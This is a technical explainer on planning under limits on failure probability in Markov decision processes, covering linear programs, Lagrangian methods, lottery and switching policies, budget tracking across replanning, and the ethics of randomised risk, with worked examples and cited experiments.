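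maximise −3c₀ − q₀ + 8c₁ + 8.5q₁

subject to

c₀ + q₀ = 1

c₁ + q₁ = c₀ + 0.9q₀

0.1q₀ + 0.05q₁ ≤ ω

with no count below 0. The 8 is the goal reward minus the cost of the careful action, and the 8.5 is 0.95 × 10 − 1.

This program is small enough to solve by hand. Using the two equations to eliminate c₀ and c₁ gives

V = 5 + 1.2q₀ + 0.5q₁.

A quick action in s0 adds 1.2 to the return and uses 0.1 of the budget, a rate of 12 per unit of budget. In s1 the rate is 0.5/0.05 = 10, so the agent should use its budget in s0 first. Setting q₀ = 1 uses 0.1, and the remaining 0.02 is enough for q₁ = 0.4, so V = 5 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 6.4.

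To turn the counts back into a policy, the planner divides each action's count by the total for its state. The agent reaches s1 in 90% of runs and is quick there in 40% of all runs, so it should be quick in s1 with probability 0.4/0.9 = 4/9.

The linear program stays manageable as the MDP grows because it has only one unknown for each state-action pair. The MDP with twenty states and more than a million deterministic policies needs 40 unknowns. *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013) shows that the method also works for more general MDPs under some technical conditions. If the linear program has an optimal solution, its value equals the optimal value of the constrained problem, and some randomised stationary policy achieves it.

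The program above assumes that every run ends. If s0 had a "wait" action, a policy that always waited would make that action's count infinite, so the program could not represent that policy. In *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2016), Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues handle dead ends by adding an unknown for each state. They treat the counts as a flow that enters at the start and leaves at the goals. The added unknowns let the flow also leave from dead ends, at a fixed penalty, and their sum is the probability of ending in a dead end.

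### The price of the limit

Solving the program for different budgets shows how much return the limit costs:

| ω | Best return | Best return without randomising | Gain per extra unit of ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 12 |
| 0.08 | 5.96 | 5.5 | 12 |
| 0.12 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 6.65 | 6.65 | 0 |

The last column shows how fast the best achievable return rises as ω, the allowed probability of failure, increases. The rate is 12 while ω is below 0.1 and 10 between 0.1 and 0.145, so allowing one more percentage point of failure adds 0.12 to the return at first and 0.10 later. Above 0.145 the rate is 0, because quick-quick already has the highest return.

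The same two numbers appeared earlier as the penalties at which the preferred policy changes. At a penalty of 10, the two actions in s1 are equally good, so the planner can mix them to meet the limit exactly.

A planner can also calculate the whole frontier instead of fixing ω in advance. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) shows how to approximate the frontier to within any chosen error ε when there are several target sets and each objective is the probability of reaching one of them. The method takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and 1/ε, which is far less than the time needed to list every undominated deterministic policy.

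### Searching for the price

A Lagrangian method finds the price by trial and error. It replaces the limit with a penalty λ and maximises

V − λ(ρ − ω).

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary MDP with a failure penalty, since λω is a constant. A policy within the budget has ρ − ω at or below 0, so its score is at least its return. The highest score is therefore an upper bound on the best return the limit allows. With ω = 0.12, the bound is 6.525 at λ = 5, 6.4 at λ = 10 and 6.42 at λ = 11. The lowest bound, 6.4, equals the true optimum, so there is no duality gap. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman (1998) studies this approach for MDPs with countably many states and proves that, under suitable conditions, there is no gap between the two corresponding linear programs. If the agent may not randomise, the best allowed return in the chain is 6.2, which is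 below the bound of 6.4, so there is a gap.

A simple version of the method solves the MDP for some λ, then raises λ if the resulting policy exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise:

new λ = λ + step size × (ρ − ω), or 0 if that is negative.

In the chain, any λ below 10 gives quick-quick, whose chance of failure is 0.025 above the limit. A λ slightly above 10 gives quick-careful, which is 0.02 below the limit. If λ is updated in small steps, it settles near 10 while the policy keeps switching between the two. Neither policy solves the problem, because quick-quick exceeds the limit and quick-careful has an expected return 0.2 lower than the best achievable within it.

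Four increases of 0.025 in λ balance five decreases of 0.02, so quick-quick is selected in about 4/9 of the rounds. Choosing one of the past policies at random before each run gives a failure probability of 0.12 and a return of 6.4. With ω = 0.1, no random choice would be needed, because quick-careful has a failure probability of exactly 0.1 and is selected for every λ between 10 and 12.

Mixing two policies is always enough in a finite problem with one limit. More generally, *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) proves that, under mild conditions, a problem with nonnegative costs and J limits has an optimal solution that mixes at most J + 1 deterministic stationary policies.

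Mixing past policies is harder when each one is a large neural network. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour. It describes methods that need no mixing because the last policy converges to the optimum. Some of them add a term to the Lagrangian to stop the switching between policies.

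### Searching without listing every state

The linear program must include every state the agent could reach, and there are often too many. A planning problem with 30 yes-or-no variables can have a billion states. *Heuristic Search Planning With Multi-Objective Probabilistic LTL Constraints* (Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2018) explains that this is why planners have moved away from methods that expand the whole state space.

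The i-dual algorithm (Trevizan et al., 2016) builds the linear program piece by piece. It begins with only the start state and treats every unexplored state as a temporary goal. For each temporary goal reached, it adds an estimate of the remaining cost, with a separate estimate for each limited quantity. The algorithm solves this small program, explores the temporary goals that the solution reaches, and repeats until the solution reaches none.

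If the estimates never exceed the true costs, i-dual returns an optimal policy. If the estimate of the main cost is too high, i-dual can return a worse policy that still stays within the limits. If the estimates for the limited quantities are too high, i-dual may miss every valid policy and wrongly report that none exists.

I-dual can need far fewer states and far less time than the full program. On a problem with five blocks that may explode, the full program covered 342,650 states and took 849 seconds on average. With estimates that guarantee an optimal policy, i-dual explored 3,466 states and took about 10 seconds. But on problems with one or two elevators, the full program usually beat every version of i-dual with that guarantee. The most informative estimates took a long time to calculate, and those that were faster to calculate guided the search too little. With an estimate that lacks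 the guarantee, i-dual solved larger elevator problems than with either of these.

These tests limited quantities such as fuel use and the expected number of exploded blocks. To limit ρ, the planner can assign a cost of 1 to each failed run, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's construction. Baumgartner and colleagues extend the idea to requirements on the order of events, such as a rescue drone circling an area before leaving. They add a record of progress to the state and assign a cost of 1 at the end of each run that meets the requirement. The expected cost then equals the probability of meeting the requirement, so restricting the cost to a range restricts the probability to the same range.

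### A game between cost and failure

Otsubo reaches a similar solution by a different method. He minimises cost under a limit on the probability of not reaching the goal, averaging the cost either over successful runs only, as in S3P, or over all runs, as in MCMP. He then turns the problem into a game between the planner and an opponent.

The game starts from a target cost k. The planner chooses a policy, and the opponent chooses whether the penalty is the policy's expected cost or its failure probability multiplied by k/ω, where ω is the allowed failure probability. A policy that keeps both penalties at or below k has an expected cost of at most k and a failure probability of at most ω. The lowest k for which such a policy exists is the best expected cost the limit allows. This version of the game uses costs averaged over all runs.

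Take the chain with ω = 0.12, leaving out the goal reward and counting only action costs. With k = 2.4, the opponent multiplies the failure probability by 20:

| Policy (s0, s1) | Cost | 20ρ | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful-careful | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| careful-quick | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| quick-careful | 2.8 | 2 | **2.4** |
| quick-quick | 1.9 | 2.9 | **2.4** |

A planner that chooses quick-quick with probability 4/9 and quick-careful otherwise brings both charges to 2.4. No policy can bring both below 2.4, because an opponent who picks one of the two charges by a fair coin toss collects at least 2.4 on average from every policy. The game is zero-sum, so whatever the opponent gains the planner loses, and the opponent's best strategy has the same role as λ. Here, choosing each charge with probability 1/2 has the same effect as a penalty of 20 for failing.

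To solve the game in larger problems, Otsubo treats the planner as uncertain about which of two MDPs it faces, one with costs for actions and one with a cost for failure. He finds the best policies for beliefs slightly on either side of the opponent's best mixture, then chooses the probability of using each. His guarantees apply to L, the discounted measure that overstates the chance of missing the goal. The version for successful runs must also track the cost so far and try every limit up to ω.

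#### The robot experiment

Otsubo tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a square room with two obstacles. The robot moves at constant speed and chooses one of five turns every 0.1 seconds, with a random error of up to 15 degrees. Hitting a wall or an obstacle ends the run. A short route passes through a narrow gap to the left of one obstacle, and a longer, safer route goes around the right side.

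He set the failure limit to 0.05 and γ to 0.999, then simulated 100,000 runs of each policy:

| Policy | Cost of a successful run | Obstacle collisions | Wall collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| safest, then lowest cost of successful runs | 19.34 | 9 | 0 |
| safest, then lowest cost of all runs | 19.32 | 12 | 0 |
| limit 0.05, lowest cost of successful runs | 16.10 | 2,735 | 279 |
| limit 0.05, lowest cost of all runs | 16.11 | 2,764 | 250 |

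Allowing failures reduced the cost of a successful run by about 17% but raised the failure rate from about 0.01% to 3%. Otsubo calls the safest policies too conservative, but whether they are depends on how expensive a collision is, and an operator would accept this many more failures only if the robot were very cheap.

The limited policies failed in 3% of runs instead of the permitted 5%. Part of the difference arises because L counts even a successful run as a small fraction of a failure. If each step gives a reward of −1, a successful run lasts about 16 steps and counts as 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 0.016, of a failure.

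Otsubo also raised the continuing cost after a wall collision from 1 to 100. The policy that minimises the cost of all runs then stopped hitting the walls, but its obstacle collisions rose to 3,083. It failed about as often as before, but through collisions that had a lower cost.

### Counting only successful runs

That last result depends on including failed runs in the cost. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026) exclude them in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*. The operator chooses a minimum probability of success, and the planner minimises the expected cost of the runs that reach the goal, subject to that minimum.

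They give the example of firefighting drones, whose operator cares only about how many arrive and how quickly. Averaging over all runs can reward early crashes. In their illustration, a safe policy always reaches the goal at a cost of 20. A risky one succeeds with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails after a cost of 5. With a failure penalty of 10, the risky policy has an average cost of

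0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19,

so it ranks first, although it is worse on both success probability and the cost of success. A penalty above about 11.7 would reverse the ranking.

Roche and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no existing planner targets this criterion. But Otsubo's version for successful runs has the same objective and limit, although he solves it with the approximation L. Roche and colleagues give an exact method for problems where costs are whole numbers and every run stays within a maximum total cost B.

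The average cost of a successful run is a ratio:

E[cost, counting failed runs as 0] / P(goal).

A standard linear program can't minimise a ratio directly, so the algorithm starts with a guess g for the lowest ratio. It then finds the allowed policy that minimises the numerator minus g × P(goal). If the minimum is 0, the guess is right. If it is negative, that policy's ratio is lower than g and becomes the next guess.

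For each guess, the policy must still meet the limit on the probability of failure. The algorithm therefore adds a bonus μ for reaching the goal and adjusts it until the policies switch from reaching the goal too rarely to reaching it often enough. A run that reaches the goal at total cost C scores C − g − μ, and a failed run scores 0, where lower scores are better. Because the score depends on the total cost, each state must include the cost so far. A single backward pass then finds the best policy.

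The result is a random choice between at most two deterministic policies, each of which may take the accumulated cost into account. Roche and colleagues prove that this choice is optimal among all policies that stay within the cost bound B. A run whose cost exceeds B counts as a failure, so a low B can rule out safe but slow routes.

#### Results on tyres and rivers

They tested the method on 16 problems. Nine were versions of Triangle Tireworld, in which a car may get a flat tyre on any move and can find spares along a longer route. The other seven were versions of Freire and Delgado's river problem. For each problem they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds and compared the cost of successful runs with that of the safest policy.

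| Problems | Average saving, conditional-cost method | Average saving, linear program with a failure penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tireworld | 10–23% | 0–7% |
| River | 23–50% | 0–40% |

The new method took less than 5 seconds on every problem, while the linear program took up to 51 seconds. However, as Roche and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison uses a measure that only the new method is designed to minimise. The averages also include thresholds that few operators would choose. In the problem that Roche and colleagues describe in detail, one threshold was 0.02, at which both methods reached the goal in only 2% of runs. The cost was 28.4 with the new method and 39.8 with the linear program.

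### Using up the budget

The conditional-cost method also has an incentive problem. Completing a run improves the score only if its total cost is below g + μ, so failing gives a better score when the run would cost more than that.

Suppose a delivery robot can finish at a cost of 2 in 90% of runs, but in the other 10% its usual route is blocked and the detour costs 20. It can also drive down the stairs, which ends the run at no cost. A robot that always delivers has an average cost of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8. With ω = 0.1, a planner that only minimises cost sends the robot down the stairs whenever the route is blocked.

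| ω | Lowest average cost of successful runs | Lowest average cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 2.95 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 |

The operator presumably meant the budget to cover accidents, but the planner uses it to avoid expensive deliveries. Minimising the cost of all runs is worse in one respect, because failing still lowers that cost after the expensive runs are gone. With ω = 0.2, the robot therefore also abandons some deliveries that would have cost 2, even though this doesn't lower the average cost of successful runs.

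Maximizing expected return avoids the problem if the reward for reaching the goal is large enough. With a reward of 30, a blocked delivery is worth 30 − 20 = 10, so the robot takes the detour whatever the budget. With a reward of 10, it is worth −10, and the robot chooses the stairs. In the two-step chain, a reward of 10 makes the return of a successful run at least 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent never gains by failing on purpose. For budgets up to 0.145, it still uses the whole budget, but on faster actions that might succeed.

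In Tireworld too, a looser limit mostly leads to shorter and riskier routes, which is what an operator who sets such a limit probably wants. The harm is greatest when the agent can predict that finishing a run will greatly reduce its return and has a way to fail that reduces it only slightly.

One remedy is to add a failure penalty κ to the objective and maximise V − κρ subject to ρ ≤ ω. With κ = 11 and ω = 0.12, the best policy in the chain is quick-careful. Its failure probability is 0.10, which is below the limit because taking more risk would add less to V than to the penalty κρ. The value of κ need not be exact, since the limit still applies if κ is too low.

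Roche and colleagues regard such unused budget as a defect. In their detailed example, the threshold was only 0.15, but the linear program's policy reached the goal with probability 0.94 when the penalty was 50, and always reached it when the penalty was 100. They conclude that the threshold is useless when the penalty is large. But an operator who asks for a success rate of at least 15% has no obvious reason to object to 94%, unless the safer policy lowers the return by more than the extra successes are worth.

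Another remedy is to add a separate limit for blocked deliveries, such as a failure rate of at most 1% among them. This adds one constraint to the linear program. It works only if the modeller anticipated the situation.

### Who sets the limit?

The planning papers mostly leave the choice of limit to the operator. Otsubo does not explain why his robot may fail in 5% of runs. Trevizan and colleagues set the limit on the expected number of exploded blocks to the smallest value that any policy could meet, to two decimal places. Their limits ranged from 0.01 to 0.91. Such limits are a demanding test of an algorithm, but they reflect what is achievable in each problem rather than what anyone would find acceptable.

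An operator who knows roughly how much harm a failure does can check a proposed limit by comparing that harm with the penalty the limit implies. In the chain, a limit of ω = 0.12 implies a penalty of 10 units of return per failure. This limit is too loose if a failure does as much harm as losing 50 units, and too strict if it does as much harm as losing 5. An operator who knows the harm exactly doesn't need a limit, because using that harm as the penalty gives the best policy.

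A limit is more useful when the person who bears the risk is not the person who earns the return. A regulator can limit the probability of an explosion without knowing what a plant's output is worth, and leave the operator to maximise yield within that limit. The disadvantage is that a uniform limit can reduce return much more at one plant than at another. If tightening the limit reduces return by 12 units per unit of failure probability at one plant and by only 1 at another, moving some of the allowance from the second plant to the first would raise total return without increasing the expected number of explosions.

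Whoever sets ω also has to decide whether it limits the chance of failure in one run or over many runs. If a robot makes 100 independent runs and is repaired or replaced after each failure, a limit of 0.05 per run allows a 99.4% chance of at least one failure. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a limit of about 0.0005 per run.

The limit should also leave room for errors in the model. If the quick action in s0 fails with probability 0.12 instead of the modeled 0.1, the policy designed for ω = 0.12 fails in about 14% of runs. If a planner uses all the failure probability it is allowed, an operator who can tolerate failure in 12% of runs should therefore set ω below 0.12.

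## When does the best policy have to randomise or keep track of its past?

Under a failure budget, random choice can help because it lets the agent take a risk in only some runs when taking it in every run would exceed the budget. In the two-step chain with ω = 0.05, always taking the quick action in s0 would use twice the budget. Tossing a fair coin to choose between careful-careful and quick-careful means the agent takes that action in half the runs. This gives an expected return of 5.6, compared with 5.5 for careful-quick at the same failure probability.

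### Why one coin toss is usually enough

The linear program for the chain has one equation for each of the two states, plus the limit, making three constraints. Such a program always has an optimal solution with no more positive unknowns than constraints, so at most three of the action counts need to be positive. Each state that the agent visits needs at least one positive count, so the agent has to randomise between two actions in at most one state. With ω = 0.05 that state is s0, where the careful and quick actions each have a count of 0.5.

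This result has several versions, depending on how rewards and costs add up over time. *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) studied long-run averages with a single limit. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* proves that an agent with K limits on long-run averages needs to randomise in at most K states. For discounted totals, *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that an agent with M limits needs at most M more actions than a stationary deterministic policy uses.

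None of these theorems covers every MDP with a goal and a failure state. The result for K long-run averages assumes that, under each deterministic policy, the process ends up in a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. A process with a goal and a failure state can end up in either. The discounted result requires a fixed start state and, as Geibel and Wysotzki point out, the same discount factor for both criteria.

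For undiscounted totals, the usual condition is that the MDP is transient, meaning that the run eventually ends under every policy. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a theorem by Feinberg and Rothblum for this case. Under the theorem, the deterministic policies in an optimal mixture can be chosen so that each differs from the next in exactly one state. For example, careful-careful and quick-careful differ only in s0.

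An agent in the chain visits each state at most once, so it can toss the coin either at the start of the run or on reaching the state. The timing matters when the agent can return to the same state many times.

### When the agent can wait for ever

Omidi and colleagues show this with an MDP that has a start state, a goal and a failure state. In the start state the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or act. Acting leaves it there with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the run, in failure with probability β and at the goal with probability 1 − β. The aim is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal, which equals the expected return if reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and all other rewards are 0.

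Suppose a stationary policy acts with probability p on every visit. In each step, the run ends with probability 0.1p and fails with probability 0.1βp. If p is above 0, the run is certain to end at some point, so

ρ = 0.1βp / 0.1p = β.

The value of p cancels out, so acting less often delays the outcome without making failure any less likely. With β = 0.1 and a budget of 0.09, the only stationary policy within the budget is to wait for ever, which never reaches the goal.

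A lottery policy can use the budget. The agent makes one random draw at the start. With probability 0.9 it acts until the run ends, and otherwise it waits forever. The policy fails with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| Policy | Goal | Failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait for ever | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| act with the same positive probability on every visit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
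| lottery: act always with probability 0.9, else wait | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| act for 21 steps, then wait for ever | 0.80 | 0.089 | 0.11 |

The last row involves no randomising. An agent that counts its steps can stop before it has used up the budget, and it does almost as well as the lottery. Here the agent must remember either the draw or the time. A stationary policy can't depend on either, so an agent following one can't try for a while and then give up.

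An agent that remembers only the time can also match the lottery exactly by randomising again at each step. It acts with probability 0.9 on the first step, 0.76 on the eleventh and 0.52 on the twenty-first. The probability falls because, under the lottery, the agent drew "wait" in a growing share of the runs still in the start state.

#### How large the loss can be

Omidi and colleagues prove that the gap between the best stationary policy and the best policy overall can be arbitrarily close to 1. For any gap ε below 1, they set β = 1 − √ε and the budget to β(1 − β). Any stationary policy that acts exceeds the budget, so the best stationary policy within the budget never reaches the goal. A lottery that acts with probability 1 − β stays within the budget and reaches the goal with probability (1 − β)² = ε. With β = 0.01, the lottery succeeds in about 98% of runs.

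The loss looks much smaller when measured in budget. In that example the limit is 0.0099, and raising it to 0.01 would let the agent act all the time and succeed in 99% of runs. The gap approaches 1 only when β is small and the budget is just below β. With β = 0.1 and a budget of 0.05, the lottery succeeds with probability 0.45, and a stationary policy would need twice the budget to do better than waiting.

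### Getting a policy from a linear program

The action counts used for the chain can't represent an agent that waits forever. Ávila and Junca (2018), in *On reachability of Markov chains*, used long-run averages instead, which works because the long-run fraction of time spent in an absorbing set equals the probability of entering it. Omidi and colleagues derive the same linear program in a different way.

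The program has two unknowns for each state-action pair. The long-run fraction of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a is z(s, a). The other unknown, y(s, a), describes the flow through the pair before the run settles down. If α(s) is the probability of starting in s, the conditions are

Σ z(s, a) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) z(s′, a′)

Σ [z(s, a) + y(s, a)] = α(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a′) y(s′, a′)

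where the sums on the left cover the actions in s, and those on the right cover all state-action pairs. No unknown may be negative. The total of z over failure states must be at most ω, and the program maximises its total over goal states.

In the example with β = 0.1 and ω = 0.09, the solution has z = 0.81 at the goal, 0.09 in failure and 0.1 for waiting in the start state. It has y = 9 for acting in the start state, which is the average number of times the agent acts under the lottery. The agent acts in nine runs out of ten, and in those runs it acts ten times on average.

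Ávila and Junca use a standard rule to turn the solution into a stationary policy. The agent chooses actions in proportion to z in any state where z is positive, and it uses y in all other states. In the start state, z is positive only for waiting, so the policy waits there for ever and reaches the goal with probability 0, although the program's optimal value is 0.81.

#### Adding a random switch

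Omidi and colleagues correct this by using both parts of the solution in the same run, following a construction by Krass and Vrieze. The agent starts in a first mode, in which it chooses actions in proportion to y where y is positive. Before each action, it switches permanently to Ávila and Junca's stationary policy with probability

z(s) / (z(s) + y(s)),

where z(s) and y(s) are totals over the actions in s. The agent has to remember only whether it has switched.

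In the example, the first mode always acts, and the probability of switching to waiting is 0.1/9.1, or 1/91, at each step. The run therefore ends before the switch with probability

(90/91 × 0.1) / (1 − 90/91 × 0.9) = 0.9,

which again gives a failure probability of 0.09 and a goal probability of 0.81. Omidi and colleagues call this a lottery policy too, although the agent draws repeatedly during the run instead of once at the start.

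They prove that the switching policy achieves the program's optimal value whenever the program has a solution. If a standard solution of the program leaves part of the budget unused, the original stationary policy is already optimal. Their correction therefore concerns problems in which the budget restricts the agent.

#### Failures that do not end the run

Ávila and Junca's problem is more general in one respect, because it lets a run continue after a failure. The agent maximises its probability of ever reaching the goal, subject to a limit on its probability of ever entering a failure set. They add a yes-or-no variable to the state to record whether the run has entered that set.

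In their five-state example, the only certain route from state 3 to the goal passes through the failure set. Runs that start in state 3 can take that route at most half the time. Runs that reach state 3 from state 1 can take it every time, because state 1 is in the failure set and they have already failed. A stationary policy without the extra variable has to treat both kinds of run alike.

The variable also makes the agent careless after its first failure. In Ávila and Junca's simulations, an object drifting across a grid stopped avoiding obstacles once it had hit one. This is optimal when the constraint limits only the probability of at least one collision, but few operators would want a robot that has bumped into one person to stop avoiding others. Making failure absorbing removes this behaviour from the model, but on a real robot the operator would need to end the run or penalise every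 collision.

### A ship and a pendulum

Omidi and colleagues tested the switching policy on a simulated ship that sails down a river in a random wind to reach a port. Hitting the banks or an island counts as failure. The ship can also do the equivalent of waiting by anchoring permanently in a patch of shallow water, where it is safe but will never arrive.

| Failure budget | Reaches port | Anchors permanently | Fails |
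|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |
| 0.15 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.35 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

They compared this policy with Ávila and Junca's stationary construction at 12 budgets between 0.05 and 0.35. The two performed equally well at three budgets. At the other nine, switching gave a relative increase of 0.27% to 15.96% in the probability of reaching the port. The largest of these increases, from 0.138 to 0.160, was at a budget of 0.068.

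The largest absolute increase was about 4.9 percentage points, at a budget of 0.3308. This is just below 0.3309, the ship's probability of failure when the limit has no effect. The best policy at this budget anchors in only about 0.02% of runs. But any anchoring gives the shallow water a positive z, so the stationary construction makes the ship anchor whenever it gets there, and it anchored in about 9% of runs.

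These gains are far smaller than the theorem's worst case. They may overstate the need for memory, because they are measured against one particular stationary policy and a better one may exist. Like the pendulum results in the same paper, these results apply to a grid model with estimated transition probabilities.

Randomising is unnecessary when the only aim is to avoid failure. In the pendulum problem, the motor only has to keep the pendulum within 0.3 radians of upright and its angular speed within 0.6 radians per second, so there is no goal probability to trade against the failure probability. Omidi and colleagues prove that in such problems a single deterministic stationary policy minimises the failure probability from every starting state. The result applies to a model with three states as well as to their pendulum model, which has about 3.3 million state-action pairs.

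### Renewing the budget halfway

A plan made under a limit on the probability of failure can look too cautious partway through. With ω = 0.1 in the two-step chain, the best policy is quick-careful. Suppose the agent survives the quick action, reaches s1 and plans again, with a limit of 0.1 on the probability of failure from there on. It now chooses the quick action, which fails in s1 with probability only 0.05. An agent that always replans this way follows quick-quick and fails in 14.5% of runs, although each of its plans met the limit.

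The agent can avoid this by keeping track of its remaining budget. Let b be the budget in state s. If the agent takes action a, it assigns a budget b(s′) to each possible next state, subject to

Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b.

A failure state needs a budget of 1, because failure there is certain, and the goal needs 0. After the quick action in s0, the rule is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b(s1) ≤ 0.1,

so b(s1) = 0 and the agent has to be careful. With ω = 0.12, b(s1) is 0.02/0.9, or about 0.022. This is 4/9 of the 0.05 needed for the quick action, so the agent takes it with probability 4/9, as in the solution to the linear program.

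Once the state includes the remaining budget, the agent can plan step by step again. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) proves this for problems with finitely many steps and finitely many random outcomes. The agent must then choose both an action and how the budget changes with each outcome. With many limits, the state space becomes very large. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) notes that adding resource information to the state makes the number of states exponential in the number of resources.

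An agent needs this bookkeeping only if it replans instead of following its original policy. It can also replan using a fixed penalty instead of a limit. At λ = 11, for example, it stays careful in s1 however often it recalculates. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, prove in a more general setting that the penalty found at the start remains valid in every state the policy can reach. The penalty alone doesn't settle ties, though. With ω = 0.12 it is 10, which makes both actions in s1 equally good, so the agent still has to remember the odds of 4/9.

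#### Should past dangers count?

Chong and colleagues wrote in response to an example by Haviv. In the example, a process moves with equal probability to a group of states where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, or to a state y where the agent chooses between two options. One option pays $10 per step. The other pays $20 but leads to bad states 10% of the time. The expected fraction of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125.

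If the agent chooses the $20 option, this fraction is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which breaks the limit, so the agent has to take the $10. But an agent that started at y could take the $20 without breaking the limit. Haviv objects that an agent at y already knows it has escaped the first group of states, so the danger in those states should not restrict its choice.

Chong and colleagues first answer that the remaining limit at y is b = 0.05, the solution of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × b = 0.125. The original policy is optimal for that stricter limit. They doubt that this answer would satisfy Haviv, and they give an example in which the same calculation makes the limit far too loose.

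In this example, a person wants to spend at most 30% of the time broke, on average, and may win a lottery. If they don't win, the best they can do within the limit is to be broke 20% of the time. With a 1% chance of winning, the limit after a win is

(0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2) / 0.01 = 10.2,

which is no limit at all, since nobody can be broke more than 100% of the time. The winner can squander everything, because winning is too unlikely for this to affect the average much.

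Haviv prefers to apply the limit to every run separately. In his example, no policy meets the limit when it is applied this way, because half the runs enter the first group of states whatever the agent does. This approach would not help with failure probabilities either, because a single run either fails or doesn't, so a limit below 1 on every run would forbid failure altogether.

Chong and colleagues propose limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. In Haviv's example, they would limit the time in bad states after each option at y and ignore the first group. The agent can then take the $20 whether it starts at y or arrives there. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) addresses the same example with a rule for the risk that remains at each stage.

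The right answer depends on what the operator has promised. If a regulator allows 100 explosions per 1,000 runs, explosions in s0 use up the allowance, so the agent has to be careful in the runs that survive. If the operator has promised passengers that no single decision will add more than 0.1 to their risk, the agent can be quick in both states. But 145 of every 1,000 runs will then fail, and the total grows with the number of decisions.

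### A limit at the start or in every state

Geibel and Wysotzki let the user choose the states in which the failure probability must not exceed ω, such as only the start state or every non-failure state. A limit at the start state restricts the average over all possible runs, so it may allow a very high risk in a rarely visited state. Suppose the agent reaches some state in 1% of runs and can take a shortcut there that fails 80% of the time. Taking the shortcut adds only 0.008 to the failure probability from the start, but a limit of 0.05 in every state would forbid it.

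They applied the limit to every state of a six-by-six grid world with ω = 0.13. The policy with the highest average return, 0.46, exceeded the limit in two of the 25 squares that were not error states. The policy with the lowest failure probabilities met the limit in all 25 and had an average return of 0.442. Their algorithm found a policy between the two that also met the limit everywhere.

A limit on the probability of failure from every state may be impossible to meet. If even the safest policy fails with probability 0.2 from one square, no policy satisfies a limit of 0.13, even if the agent almost never visits that square. The modeller then has to exclude the square or raise the limit.

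Even if the limit on the probability of failure applies from every state, an agent can't safely replan in each state as if the full limit were available again. With a limit of 0.1, quick-quick is allowed from s1, where it fails with probability 0.05, but not from s0, where it fails with probability 0.145. The same policy has to meet the limit from both states, so an agent in s1 has to consider how its choice affects the risk from s0.

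The limit also makes the best policy depend on the start state. With ω = 0.1, an agent that starts in s0 should be careful in s1, whereas one that starts in s1 should be quick. No policy is best from both, so Otsubo solves a separate problem for each start state. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives another two-state example, in which the best probability of staying put depends on how likely the agent is to start in each state.

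If the start state is random, a limit on the average probability of failure lets safe starts offset dangerous ones. Suppose one run in ten begins in a state where the probability of failure is at least 0.3 under any policy, and the other runs can avoid failure entirely. The average can be as low as 0.03, which meets a limit of 0.05, but an agent that starts in the dangerous state still fails with probability at least 0.3.

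### Objections to drawing lots

A lottery deliberately exposes some runs to more danger than others. With ω = 0.05 in the chain, half the runs go through s0 carefully, with no risk, and the other half go through quickly, with a 10% risk, depending on a coin toss. If each run carries a passenger, the operator knows after the toss which passengers face twice the permitted risk. The careful-quick policy gives every passenger a 5% risk and lowers the return by only 0.1.

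One reply is that before the fair coin is tossed, every passenger has the same 5% chance of dying under either policy. This is a good defence if the limit applies to each passenger's risk at boarding. It fails if the operator owes each passenger reasonable care during the journey, because the result of a coin toss is a poor reason for driving someone dangerously.

The lottery in the three-state example meets the limit of 0.09 only on average. Every run that tries to reach the goal fails with probability 0.1, and the average is lower because one run in ten never tries. An operator who has to keep failures to an average of 90 per 1,000 requests can reasonably cancel 100 of those requests. But if the limit applies to the journeys that take place, cancelling some doesn't lower the risk of the others.

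The operator can rule this out by requiring every policy in the draw to meet the limit by itself. Randomising then doesn't help, because the average return of the permitted policies can't be higher than the return of the best one. In the chain with ω = 0.05, the operator following this rule chooses careful-quick and loses 0.1 of return.

Limits on costs can allow similar variation between runs. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs problems in which the best policy under a limit on the average cost, or on the probability of overspending, exceeds the budget by an arbitrarily large amount in some runs. It studies a stricter requirement, that no run exceeds the budget at any time. This suits fuel or money, which an agent can measure as it goes. Applied to failure, the requirement again means that the probability of failure must be 0.

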